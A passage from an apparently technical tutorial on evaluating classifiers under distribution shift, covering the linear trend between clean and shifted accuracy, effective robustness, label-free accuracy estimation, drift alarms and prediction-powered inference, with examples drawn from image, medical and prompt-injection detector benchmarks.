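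The argument requires θ to be independent of Δ. An attacker who knows the model can break the line by choosing the Δ that does the most damage. Training on extra data that already contain the shift can also break it, by putting the model above the line. The clouds must also keep their shape. Adding equal noise in every direction changes the shape of a long, thin cloud, which might explain the poor fit for Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10. In a test of this explanation, replacing that noise with noise that varies in the same directions as the CIFAR-10 images raised R² from 0.44 to 0.93. That is a good result for such a crude model, but it doesn't let a tester predict which real shifts will produce a line.

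### Effective and relative robustness

If most models lie on a line, a model above it has something the others lack. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, call this effective robustness:

effective robustness = shifted accuracy − β(clean accuracy).

Here β(x) is the baseline shifted accuracy of ordinary models with clean accuracy x. The team fits it as a straight line on the log-odds scale, which is very similar to the probit scale.

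Their example has one model that goes from 80% to 75% and another that goes from 90% to 76%. Adding invented baselines of 70% and 78% gives:

| | Clean accuracy | Shifted accuracy | Accuracy drift | Baseline | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 75% | 5 points | 70% | +5 points |
| Model B | 90% | 76% | 14 points | 78% | −2 points |

As with relative mCE, the model with the better robustness score is less accurate on shifted data, so a user should still prefer B. Effective robustness is more useful to a researcher who wants to know whether A's training method is worth applying to a stronger model.

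Because a method can raise effective robustness while making a model worse everywhere, Taori and colleagues add a second measure:

relative robustness = shifted accuracy with the method − shifted accuracy without it.

If A were a modified version of B, its relative robustness would be 75 − 76 = −1 point. Effective and relative robustness can differ more in real cases. When the team compared accuracy on single video frames with accuracy on the worst neighbouring frame, adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one video collection, but an average relative robustness of −8.5 points.

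### Synthetic and natural robustness

Taori and colleagues measured both quantities for 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions. Developers had trained 86 of the models with methods meant to make them robust, such as adversarial training or distorting the training images. The team wanted to know whether robustness to synthetic changes, which are easy to test, carries over to unaltered photographs.

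Robustness to corruptions or worst-case perturbations seldom predicted robustness to natural shift. Among models with special training or extra data, effective robustness to corruptions had a correlation of 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNet-V2. For worst-case perturbations, the correlation was −0.05. Some single corruptions, such as blur and changes in brightness, were better predictors than the average over all corruptions, but models trained on them were not noticeably more robust on natural data.

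Training on much more varied data was the only approach that helped on several natural shifts, but it did not help reliably. One model trained on 300 million images dropped 7.5 points on ImageNet-V2 instead of the expected 8.6, while another trained on the same collection was 0.2 points below the baseline. A gain of one point is small even for a test with 10,000 images.

Gains were larger on ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects. Combining two methods for distorting training images gave 11.2 points of effective robustness, and one adversarially trained model had 22.7, with a relative robustness of +5.7. So a synthetic method can help with a particular natural shift, but the tester has to check it on that shift.

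More recent results on text are no more encouraging. *When Benchmarks Lie* tests seven standard methods for making the malicious-prompt detectors work on new sources. The best method gained 0.7 points and the worst lost 1.75, while the Llama detector's gap was 8.4 points.

Robustness to one natural shift may not carry over to another either. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, trained language models to judge how two sentences are logically related and tested them on seven other datasets for the same task. At several points during training, they computed how far accuracy on each dataset was above or below what clean accuracy predicted, then correlated these differences between pairs of datasets. Some pairs had a strong positive correlation for one model and a negative one for another. These changes showed no pattern by model size or training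 set.

One of their models scored 86.0% on one unfamiliar dataset and 49.7% on another, where guessing gives 50%. Some models also scored near 50% on several of the seven datasets. Differences between scores in that range are mostly noise, so weak correlations on those datasets are unsurprising. But a buyer who saw only the 86.0% score would still have badly overestimated how well the model handles unfamiliar data.

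### Models trained on different or undisclosed data

Image models such as CLIP seemed to overturn the 2020 findings because their effective robustness was far higher than that of earlier models. CLIP learned from captioned web images and can classify ImageNet photographs without training on ImageNet. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) traces CLIP's effective robustness to the kind of data it learned from. The amount of data can't be the reason, because training on a random part of a dataset lowers a model's accuracy but leaves its effective robustness unchanged.

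Varied data might teach a model something general about objects, or the web images might already include the supposedly unfamiliar styles. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) tested these two explanations. The researchers labelled 19,000 web images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, and used most of them to train a classifier to sort about 200 million more. At least 7.9% of these, some 16 million images, were renditions such as sketches and paintings, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet's training set. The researchers then trained CLIP on 57 million natural images only, and it did noticeably worse on renditions. Renditions were shifted data for this model, but they were already partly familiar to the original CLIP.

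The choice of clean test set creates a similar problem. A baseline requires a clean test set from the same source as the training data, but models trained on different sources have no such test set in common. Suppose model A was trained on photos from one website and model B on photos from another. Each gets 80% on photos from its own site, 70% on photos from the other's, and 65% on a set of drawings. With A's site as the clean test, the baseline accuracy on drawings is 65% for a model with 80% clean accuracy and 54% for one with 70%, so B appears to have 11 points of effective robustness and A none. With B's site as the clean test, the result is reversed, although the two models are equally accurate on the drawings.

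Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, found such a reversal in practice. They compared models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs. The YFCC models looked more robust when ImageNet was the clean test, and the ImageNet models generally did when YFCC was. The team's remedy is to predict shifted accuracy from both clean accuracies at once:

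log-odds(shifted) = w₁ × log-odds(clean 1) + w₂ × log-odds(clean 2) + b.

When shifted accuracy is predicted from accuracy on two clean test sets, the fit is a plane instead of a line. On one variant of CIFAR-10, this reduced the average effective robustness of ImageNet models from 3.9 points to 0.6, so most of their apparent advantage came from the choice of clean test. CLIP's advantage also shrank.

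To fit such a plane, the tester needs a clean test set for each training source and many models trained on those sources. The tester has neither for a commercial model with undisclosed training data, and can't tell which data would count as clean for it or whether the "shifted" data are new to it. It is then better to report the model's accuracy on each test set and omit effective robustness.

### Camelyon17

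All of this assumes the linear trend, which some datasets don't show. Camelyon17 contains small images of tissue from several hospitals, to be classified by whether they contain a tumour. The hospitals stain and scan their slides differently. Miller and colleagues tested models on images from a hospital not in the training data. Among models with 95% clean accuracy, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than chance, to 95%.

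Averaging each type of model over ten training runs didn't remove this variation, and heavily distorting the training images only partly reduced it. The variation may occur because images from the same slide are similar. In an artificial version of CIFAR-10 with many near-copies, repetition in the test set made shifted accuracy much more variable.

In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023) took ten networks that differed only in the random numbers used in training. They retrained the last layer of each many times, for between one and ten passes through the data. In nearly every network, the versions with higher clean accuracy tended to be less accurate at the new hospital. Plotting all ten networks together after ten passes hides this pattern, because the networks differ so much that the points form a vertical strip.

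The ordinary versions of a network differed little in clean accuracy, and the trade-off became obvious only when the team added classifiers trained to rely on different features. But inverse trends also appeared on four of five further datasets. One of these, Waterbirds, is an artificial set of bird photographs whose backgrounds in the test were chosen to mislead. Another uses abstracts of scientific papers from different periods.

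The next table lists patterns that a tester may find. Wenzel and colleagues observed the first four, and Teney and colleagues later added the fifth.

| Pattern of points | Likely reason | Choosing by clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Rising line | The shift is mild | Works well |
| Vertical strip | Several cues work on clean data, but only some on shifted data | Little help |
| Low horizontal line | The shift is so severe that every model fails | Makes no difference |
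| No clear trend | Training leads to many different solutions | Unreliable |
| Falling line | A cue helps on clean data and misleads on shifted data | Favours the worse models |

### Noisy labels and collapsed models

Wrong labels in the training data can also turn a rising line into a falling one. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 networks on satellite photographs in which the type of site was artificially linked to the region. When the labels were correct, networks with higher clean accuracy did better on shifted data. The team then corrupted labels with a probability of 0.5 and trained networks until they reproduced every label, including the wrong ones. Among these networks, those with higher clean accuracy did worse on shifted data. Networks that had not fully memorised the wrong labels still showed a rising trend, though a weaker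 one.

To memorise a wrong label, a network has to use details that have nothing to do with the correct class. The effect of relying on such details is easy to calculate for a linear classifier. Suppose the classifier labels an input positive if its score is above 0, and a typical positive input scores 1. Suppose it also gives a weight of 0.01 to each of 300 irrelevant features. If these features vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, together they change the score by only about 0.01 × √300 = 0.17, which rarely matters on clean data. But if a shift moves each feature by 0.5 in the harmful direction, the score falls by 300 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 1.5, and the typical positive input becomes a false negative.

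More training data may not improve accuracy under shift. In the team's simulations with noisy labels, larger training sets raised clean accuracy but lowered shifted accuracy, because they also contained more wrong labels to memorise. The simulations used a noise rate of 0.5, which is far above that of most real datasets. In a second experiment, on coloured digits, the trend between clean and shifted accuracy remained positive when noise was low. The reversal is therefore most likely where labels are poor and the developer trains until no training errors remain.

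A rising line can also be meaningless. In *Data Curation Matters*, Mattioli, Ait-Hadichou and colleagues (2025) used US census records to predict whether people earned more than $50,000. They converted each record into an embedding with a language model and trained classifiers on the embeddings without further preparation. Across 4,615 configurations, many classifiers that had worked on the original tables gave every person the same answer.

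The accuracy of a classifier that always gives the same answer is the share of people for whom that answer is right. If 60% of people in one state and 80% in another earn less than the threshold, every classifier that always answers "less" is plotted at 60% and 80%, and every one that always answers "more" at 40% and 20%. A line through these two points has an R² of 1, although no classifier has learned anything. Looking at a few confusion tables before fitting the line would show that each classifier always gives the same answer.

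### A useful regularity or an artefact of the benchmarks

The trend may be common partly because of which datasets researchers test on. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that many popular benchmarks can't test what people use them for, namely whether a model depends on accidental cues. The scanned invoices can illustrate the argument. Suppose a classifier that reads the text of a document is 90% accurate in any office, while the grey margin gives the right answer for 95% of documents in the first office. Developers build several classifiers that go by the margin for some documents and by the text for the rest:

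| Documents sorted by margin | First office (clean) | Office where the margin is right 92% of the time | Office where it is right 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 20% | 91% | 90.4% | 73% |
| 50% | 92.5% | 91% | 47.5% |
| All | 95% | 92% | 5% |

In the second office, the classifiers form a rising line, and the one that ignores the text scores highest. Its weakness shows only in the third office, where the line falls. A benchmark can therefore measure dependence on a cue only if relying on that cue actually hurts accuracy on the shifted data, and in that case there should be no strong rising trend. Most of the datasets the team examined in two widely used collections, DomainBed and WILDS, had a rising trend.

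Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a medical case where this matters. X-rays of collapsed lungs often include a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. A classifier that looks for the tube may do well at any hospital whose archive contains treated patients, but miss the untreated patients who need help. Salaudeen and colleagues advise researchers to prefer datasets without the trend, and to look for events that break old correlations, such as a pandemic. But the lack of a trend isn't enough by itself, because a small or repetitive test set can also scatter the points.

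This criticism doesn't contradict the measurements by Miller and colleagues. The line is useful to someone whose new data differ from the old in the same ways as the benchmark's do, whatever cues the models rely on. It misleads when someone takes it as evidence that models don't rely on accidental cues, or extends it to a setting where those cues fail.

Positive and negative correlations between clean and shifted accuracy can both occur within one dataset. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained 1,800 classifiers on chest X-rays from four collections and tested them on a fifth. Over all 71,433 new images, the correlation was 0.86. They then used an algorithm to search for the images on which the correlation was most negative, and found a subset of 55,000 where it was −0.60. On six other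 test sets, the largest subset with a correlation below −0.3 contained between 6% and 50% of the data.

A search like this could pick up chance patterns, so the team chose the images using some of the models and checked the correlation on others. Random subsets kept the positive trend, and the images that models most often got wrong showed almost no trend, so the algorithm wasn't just collecting hard or mislabelled images. However, the team used the same images for all the models, so the check doesn't establish that new patients would follow the pattern. A negative correlation also doesn't measure how many points of accuracy a model would lose. In Jarvis's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, a member of the team says that the best average model could be the worst one for up to 75% of new data. A correlation of −0.60 supports only the weaker claim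 that better models tend to do worse on those images.

The result is more useful when the images share a recognisable feature. For example, models that improved overall did worse on patients with disease of the lining of the lungs or an enlarged central chest. A hospital can check for this without a search algorithm by plotting clean accuracy against shifted accuracy for each diagnosis.

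## Estimating accuracy on new inputs with few labels or none

Labels for new inputs often arrive late or not at all. A music service that predicts which subscribers will leave must wait weeks to learn who did, although it has their records and the classifier's predictions from the start. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved that accuracy on new inputs can't be calculated from the unlabelled inputs and the old labelled data without assumptions about how the old and new data differ.

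### Why unlabelled inputs are not enough

Suppose a crude filter labels a message "malicious" if it contains a link. The developer tests it on 1,000 labelled messages:

| | Malicious | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Contains a link | 450 | 150 |
| No link | 50 | 350 |

The filter is right about 450 + 350 = 800 messages, or 80%. In a new setting, only 36% of messages contain a link, down from 60%. Nobody has labelled the new messages, and at least two explanations fit them perfectly:

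| What stayed the same | Share of new messages that are malicious | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| How likely a message with (or without) a link is to be malicious: covariate shift | 35% | 83% |
| How often malicious and harmless messages contain links: label shift | 10% | 72% |

Accuracy has risen by three points under one explanation and fallen by eight under the other. Collecting more unlabelled messages doesn't show which is right, because it only makes the 36% estimate more precise. If the labelling rule may also have changed in any way, every accuracy from 0% to 100% is possible.

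Garg and colleagues show that this problem is general. We can work out the accuracy of every possible classifier only if the old data, the new inputs and the assumptions together determine the new labelling rule, P(y | x). That rule also determines the best possible classifier, so estimating accuracy is in general as hard as finding that classifier. It follows that no single method works for every kind of shift. Each method below gives good estimates when its assumption holds, but the new inputs alone aren't enough to confirm that it does.

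### Importance weighting

The 83% in the table comes from importance weighting, which gives each old labelled input a weight equal to its frequency in the new setting divided by its frequency in the old one:

estimated accuracy = (1/n) × Σ_i w(x_i) × 1[prediction for x_i is correct], with w(x) = q(x)/p(x).

Messages with a link get a weight of 0.36/0.60 = 0.6, and the others get 0.64/0.40 = 1.6. The estimated accuracy is (450 × 0.6 + 350 × 1.6)/1,000 = 83%. Under label shift, the tester would weight by class instead, which gives the 72%.

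Weighting by input requires that P(y | x) is unchanged and that every kind of new input also occurs in the old data. It becomes unreliable when a kind of input was rare in the old data but is common in the new data. If 10 of 1,000 old inputs represent 20% of the new ones, each gets a weight of 20. A common rule of thumb for the effective number of inputs, (Σw)²/Σw², gives about 215 instead of 1,000.

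For photographs or long customer records, nobody knows the two frequencies, so the tester usually estimates the weights with a classifier that distinguishes old inputs from new ones. Some testers also cap the weights, which reduces the noise but biases the estimate if the true weights are larger than the cap.

A fault in the data can break the assumption even when the people behind the data haven't changed. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, demonstrated this with a classifier that predicts which subscribers of a music service will leave. They estimated its F1 score, 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1. In one scenario, more of the users were people who seldom listened. In another, a failed database lookup set the recorded listening of a random half of users to zero. Both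 changes lower the activity that the classifier receives as input. The table gives the average error of each estimate over 30 random draws:

| What changed | Assuming F1 stayed the same | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Failed lookup | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Importance weighting estimated accuracy almost exactly after the change in behaviour, but after the failed lookup its estimate was worse than assuming that accuracy had not changed. In the old data, users with no recorded listening were inactive and often left. After the lookup failed, many users with a recorded zero were still listening, so giving more weight to the old inactive users made the estimate worse. Optimal transport matches each new record to an old one and copies its label. This works if a fault altered the records but not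 the users' behaviour, and is weak if the behaviour itself changed.

Leest and colleagues propose reproducing a known fault on the old labelled data, then weighting that data by features the fault didn't affect. For the subscriber data with missing values, the average error in estimated F1 was 0.07, compared with 0.10 for ordinary importance weighting and 0.11 for assuming no change. These tests assumed that engineers had already identified the fault. In a simulated twelve-week run, the method missed a sharp decline in a week when the share of users leaving nearly doubled.

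### Summing calibrated probabilities

Most classifiers output a score for each class. A classifier is calibrated if these scores match actual frequencies, so that 80% of the inputs with a score of 0.8 are positive. If the scores are calibrated, the tester can add them up to get an expected confusion table. Here are five inputs with a threshold of 0.5:

| Score | Expected TP | Expected FP | Expected FN | Expected TN |
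|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 | – | – |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.20 | – | – |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 | – | – |
| 0.30 | – | – | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.10 | – | – | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Total | 2.35 | 0.65 | 0.40 | 1.60 |

Expected accuracy is (2.35 + 1.60)/5 = 79%, and the same totals give estimates of about 78% for precision and 85% for recall. If only accuracy is needed, the totals are unnecessary, because expected accuracy always equals the classifier's average confidence in the labels it chose, here (0.95 + 0.80 + 0.60 + 0.70 + 0.90)/5 = 79%.

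Humphrey, Kuberski and colleagues used this method in *Machine-learning classification of astronomical sources* (2022) on classifiers that identify quasars, the very bright centres of some distant galaxies, from brightness and colour measurements. They trained three classifiers on a small sample from one strip of sky and applied them everywhere else. The F1 score was about 0.8 over most of the sky but fell to about 0.2 where the Milky Way adds many stars. The estimates also fell there, and were off by 11% to 12% of the true score on average.

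That is a good result for a method that needs no new labels, although six of the paper's eight authors worked for NannyML, the company that makes the software. The method requires calibrated scores and an unchanged labelling rule. In preliminary experiments on other data, Humphrey and colleagues found that estimates were less accurate when the rule had changed.

### Why calibration fails under shift

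Developers calibrate a classifier on clean data so that its scores match how often it is right, but the match may not hold in a new setting. If the classifier that sorts documents by their grey scanner margin were calibrated, it would assign 95% confidence to every answer. In the office with a single scanner, its accuracy falls to 50%, but its confidence, and therefore the estimated accuracy, stays at 95%.

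Better calibration on clean data makes the average-confidence estimate more accurate, but often not accurate enough. Temperature scaling, a common technique, divides a network's raw output scores by a constant chosen to make the probabilities fit the clean labels. In tests by Garg and colleagues on satellite photographs from other years and regions, it reduced the estimate's error from 33.5 percentage points to 12.8.

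A good calibration figure can also be misleading when one class is rare. Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested three published detectors of prompt injections, which are instructions planted in a text to divert a language model from its task. The usual calibration error sorts inputs into groups by score, finds the gap in each group between the average score and the share of actual attacks, and averages these gaps over all inputs. For the larger of two detectors from Meta, the results were:

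| | Ordinary prompts | Documents with planted scams or misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| Share of inputs that are attacks | 40% | 7% |
| Average score on attacks | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| Calibration error, all inputs | 0.302 | 0.062 |

The detector gave attacks even lower scores on the documents, but its calibration error fell because there were fewer attacks to underrate. An error of 0.062 is still large when only 7% of inputs are attacks. If the scores are too low throughout, they add up to about 8 attacks among the 838 documents, when there were 60.

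Biswas also computes the calibration error on attacks alone, which is 0.907 for the documents, and treats it as a sign of severe miscalibration. That figure is hard to interpret by itself, because a detector that gave every document a score of 7% would be perfectly calibrated on this test set but have an error of 0.93 on attacks alone. Shift also can't fully explain the poor calibration scores, since all three detectors were already badly calibrated on the ordinary prompts.

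Confidence can even rise as accuracy falls. In the cascade that Mitra and colleagues tested, the small network passed 51% of the clean ten-class images on to the larger one, but only 34% to 39% of the gradually perturbed ones, although these were harder. Heavier noise also worsened the selection of images to pass on, from 0.69 to about 0.35 on a scale where 0 is random and 1 is ideal. The larger network could still classify many of the noisy images, and Mitra and colleagues estimate that poor selection lowered the cascade's accuracy by about 19 points.

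### Thresholded confidence

Garg and colleagues propose a method that doesn't need calibrated scores. The tester picks a confidence cut-off so that the share of clean inputs below it equals the classifier's error rate on clean data. The share of new inputs below the same cut-off is the estimated error rate on those inputs. For example, if the classifier is 90% accurate on clean data, the tester sets the cut-off so that 10% of clean inputs fall below it. If 25% of the new inputs fall below it, the estimated accuracy is 75%.

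The inputs below the cut-off don't have to be the ones that the classifier gets wrong. The estimate is exact whenever confident errors and unconfident correct answers are equally common, because

estimated accuracy − true accuracy = share of confident errors − share of unconfident correct answers.

On clean data the two shares are equal by construction. Suppose that 750 of 1,000 new inputs are above the cut-off, so the method estimates 75% accuracy. If 150 of those 750 are wrong and 100 of the 250 below the cut-off are right, true accuracy is (600 + 100)/1,000 = 70%, and the estimate is 5 points too high. The method fails badly when a shift produces many confident errors, for example when the new images include an unfamiliar breed of dog that the classifier labels as a wolf.

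Garg and colleagues prove that, given enough data, the estimate is correct for a simple linear classifier with one genuine feature and one accidental cue, no matter how much the cue's link to the label changes. But the estimate can be too high if the genuine feature also covers a narrower range of values in the new setting.

### Agreement between models

Another approach is to train two copies of a classifier that differ only in their random seed, and to use the share of new inputs on which they disagree as an estimate of the error rate. This works if the copies, taken together, are calibrated. Suppose that for one kind of input, 80% of such copies answer "positive" and 20% answer "negative". Two random copies then disagree with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32%. If 80% of these inputs really are positive, a random copy is wrong with probability 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8, which is also 32%. But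 if a shift leaves only half of them positive, two copies still disagree 32% of the time, while a random copy is wrong 50% of the time.

The estimate is even worse when the copies have learned the same accidental cue. Two classifiers that both sort by the grey margin always agree, so the estimated error in the office with a single scanner would be zero.

Another version uses many different models. If their clean and shifted accuracies follow a linear trend, the agreement between pairs of models often follows the same line. The tester can fit the line to agreement rates, which require no labels, and use it to estimate each model's accuracy on the new inputs from its clean accuracy. There is no reason to expect this to work on data without a linear trend.

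### How far off the estimates are

Garg and colleagues compared these methods on a range of image datasets. The table gives the average error of the accuracy estimates, in percentage points, after temperature scaling. The last two rows come from tests where each class contains kinds of object absent from training, such as new breeds in the class "dog".

| New inputs | Importance weighting | Average confidence | Disagreement of two copies | Thresholded confidence |
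|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, replication | 5.7 | 6.9 | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.5 | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| ImageNet, corruptions | 10.1 | 8.5 | 6.3 | 4.9 |
| Satellite photographs | 4.3 | 12.8 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| New kinds of object, 13 broad classes | 22.0 | 21.6 | 20.6 | 6.6 |
| New kinds of object, 26 classes of non-living things | 31.5 | 29.9 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

Thresholded confidence had the smallest error in every row, but its average error on four datasets with new kinds of object was still between 7 and 18 points. A tester with only unlabelled inputs may not know whether they contain new kinds of object, and so can't tell whether to expect an error of one point or 18.

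In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) ran a broader comparison of 10 methods, using 29 datasets and 1,444 trained models. They judged each method by the rank correlation between its scores and the models' true accuracies, rather than by how far its estimates were from those accuracies, because many of the methods output only a score that should rise with accuracy. The correlation is 1 if the method puts the models in the right order, 0 if its order is unrelated to the right one, and −1 if the order is exactly reversed. They counted a method as effective on a dataset if the correlation was above 0.7.

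| Dataset | What is new | Thresholded confidence | Agreement | Effective methods, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Corruptions | 0.95 | 0.99 | 9 |
| ImageNet-C, harshest level | Corruptions | 0.93 | 0.93 | 4 |
| NICO++ | Backgrounds | 0.97 | 0.93 | 9 |
| ImageNet-V2 | Replication | 0.99 | 1.00 | 5 |
| iWildCam | Camera locations | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0 |
| Camelyon17 | Hospital | 0.30 | −0.64 | 2 |
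| CelebA | Only the weakest subgroup | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0 |
| CheXpert | Only the weakest subgroup | 0.05 | −0.53 | 1 |

Most methods ranked models well on the corrupted CIFAR images, which earlier papers often used to test such methods. Results on natural shifts were mixed, and the methods mostly failed on the three subgroup datasets. On Camelyon17, where models show no clear linear trend, ranking models by agreement gave an order closer to the reverse of the correct one than to the correct one.

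The CelebA result shows the danger of confident errors. The task is to decide whether a person in a photograph has blond hair. Most blond people in the training data are women, so networks learn to rely on sex and confidently label blond men "not blond". The test set has only 180 images, all of blond men. Each model's accuracy is therefore uncertain by up to 7 points, which probably explains some of the weak correlations. It can't explain one method's correlation of −0.92. That method assumes that class frequencies have hardly changed, but every image in this test has the same correct label.

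Small groups aren't a problem in themselves. Yu and colleagues also applied five of the methods to a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, one class of object at a time. Average correlations ranged from 0.64 to 0.79, much higher than on the subgroup datasets. This supports their view that accidental cues are the main cause of the failures.

Estimates can have a high rank correlation with true accuracy and still be far off. If a method estimates 95%, 93% and 90% for three models whose true accuracies are 70%, 65% and 60%, its rank correlation is 1, but every estimate is at least 25 points too high. Rank correlation is useful for choosing among many models, but someone monitoring a single classifier needs to know how far the estimate is from the true accuracy. Even for choosing a model, the overall correlation can overstate how well the method ranks the top candidates.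 In one example with new backgrounds, the correlation was 0.95 over all the models but only 0.46 among those the method ranked highest.

Although the argument about two copies requires calibration, agreement can rank models well even when they are poorly calibrated. It reached 0.98 on microscope images of cells from new experimental batches, where calibration was much worse than on ImageNet-R, the collection of artistic renditions.

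Without using any new inputs, some researchers try to predict how well a network will generalise, for example from how sharply its error rises when its weights change slightly. Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, tested many such measures on CIFAR-10. A measure that ranked networks well on clean images didn't reliably do so on corrupted ones, and the best choice depended partly on the type of network.

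### What a drift alarm shows

Companies that can't measure accuracy often rely on alarms from drift detectors. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared ways of detecting drift in images. The most successful approach was to run old and new images through an existing classifier and compare its outputs. For each class, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of that class's score on the old and new images. With ten classes, the alarm sounds if any p-value is below 0.05/10, a correction that keeps the false-alarm rate at 5% or less.

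An alarm is good evidence that something has changed, but its p-value depends on the number of inputs as well as the size of the change. Return to the image classifier that is 38 points less accurate on dim images than on clear ones:

| Share of dim images, old → new | Images in each sample | p-value | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% → 5.5% | 100,000 | less than 0.000001 | 0.2 points |
| 5% → 12% | 100 | 0.08 | 2.7 points |

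The test detects the first change, which hardly affects accuracy, but at the usual 5% level it misses the second, which lowers accuracy by 2.7 points. A test that detects no change is therefore weak evidence that accuracy has held up, especially with few inputs.

A large change in the data can also do little harm. In one week of Leest and colleagues' subscriber simulation, profile lookups failed for a substantial share of users, but fixing them would have improved the F1 score very little. Correcting a changed payment code would have improved it most.

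Rabanser and colleagues suggest a way to check, with few labels, whether a detected change is harmful. The tester trains a second classifier to tell old inputs from new, picks the inputs it most confidently identifies as new, and has people label them. If the original classifier does badly on these inputs, the change deserves attention. Its accuracy on them isn't an estimate of overall accuracy, because the tester chose the most unusual inputs.

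### Buying labels

A random sample of new inputs, labelled by people, gives an estimate of accuracy that requires no assumption about the shift. The sample often doesn't have to be large. For an expected accuracy p and a 95% margin of error m, the number of labels is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m².

| Margin of error at 80% accuracy | Labels needed |
|---|---|
| ± 5 points | 246 |
| ± 3 points | 683 |
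| ± 2 points | 1,537 |
| ± 1 point | 6,147 |

A tester who can't guess the accuracy in advance can use p = 50%, which gives the largest sample size, 385 labels for a margin of ±5 points. A few hundred labels are enough to detect a serious drop in accuracy, but a precise estimate requires thousands. The sample must be random. If the tester labels only inputs that triggered an alarm, or only those on which the classifier was unsure, the measured accuracy applies only to those inputs.

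Measuring recall for a rare class takes many more labels. To estimate a recall of 80% to within 5 points, the tester needs 246 actual positives. If 1% of messages are malicious, she would have to label about 24,600 random messages to find that many. Labelling only the messages that the filter flagged is far less work, but it measures precision rather than recall, because the missed attacks are among the messages that the filter let through.

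Checking every class separately requires even more labels. In *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) studied classifiers that return a set of plausible labels instead of one. The set should include the correct label at least, say, 90% of the time within every class. A classifier could always achieve this by returning every label, so the difficulty is keeping the sets small.

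They proved that even unlimited unlabelled inputs can't in general determine how small the sets can safely be. With labels from the new setting, the number needed per class grows in proportion to log K / ε², where K is the number of classes and ε is the tolerated error in the cut-off that decides which classes enter the set. The total is K times that, so going from 10 classes to 1,000 multiplies the labels per class by about three and the total by about 300. If labellers can't choose which class they receive, rare classes further increase the number of labels needed, as in the recall example.

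### Combining a few labels with many predictions

Prediction-powered inference reduces the number of labels needed by using a second model's guesses for the rest. Suppose a company has 10,000 new messages and pays people to label a random 250 of them. A language model, acting as a judge, labels all 10,000. The company can then assess its filter on the 250 messages by both sets of labels:

| | Filter right according to the judge | Filter wrong according to the judge |
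|---|---|---|
| Filter right according to people | 195 | 5 |
| Filter wrong according to people | 15 | 35 |

The filter is right on 80% of these messages according to people and 84% according to the judge. Over all 10,000 messages, the judge's labels give 81%. By the judge's standard, then, the 250 messages happened to be about 3 points easier than the rest, so the 80% is probably too high. The method corrects for this:

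estimate = accuracy on the labelled sample + ω × (judge's figure for all inputs − judge's figure for the labelled sample).

The weight ω depends on how closely the judge's verdicts on the filter match people's. Its best value is the covariance of the two sets of verdicts divided by the variance of the judge's verdicts, which here is (0.78 − 0.80 × 0.84)/(0.84 × 0.16) = 0.80. The estimated accuracy is therefore 80 + 0.80 × (81 − 84) = 77.6%.

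The gain in precision depends on the correlation r between the two sets of verdicts. With n labelled and N unlabelled inputs, the method multiplies the variance of the estimate by

1 − r² / (1 + n/N).

Here r is 0.74, so the margin of error shrinks from ± 5.0 points to ± 3.4, about what 530 labels would give without the judge. If r were 0.3, the margin would shrink only to ± 4.7.

A poor judge therefore makes the method less useful but doesn't bias the result. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (Zou, Witten and Williamson, 2026) shows that in large samples the estimate is at least as precise as one from the labelled inputs alone, provided ω is chosen well. The paper also extends the method to recall, the false-positive rate and the AUC, which the original 2023 version couldn't easily handle. More elaborate statistical methods can be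 even more precise but are harder to apply.

The judge must not have learned from the 250 labelled messages, since its labels would then be better there than elsewhere. The filter's own predicted labels can't serve as the judge's either. The filter is always right by its own labels, so both of the judge's figures would be 100% and the correction would be zero. The filter's confidence scores can be used, even if badly calibrated, because the labelled sample corrects for their bias.

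All of this applies when the labelled messages are a random sample of the new ones. If a company saves money by using old labelled messages instead, the labelled and unlabelled inputs may have different distributions. Zou and colleagues give versions of the method for this case, but these require P(y | x) to be the same for old and new messages, which the company can't check without labelling some new ones.

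## Reporting accuracy and robustness together

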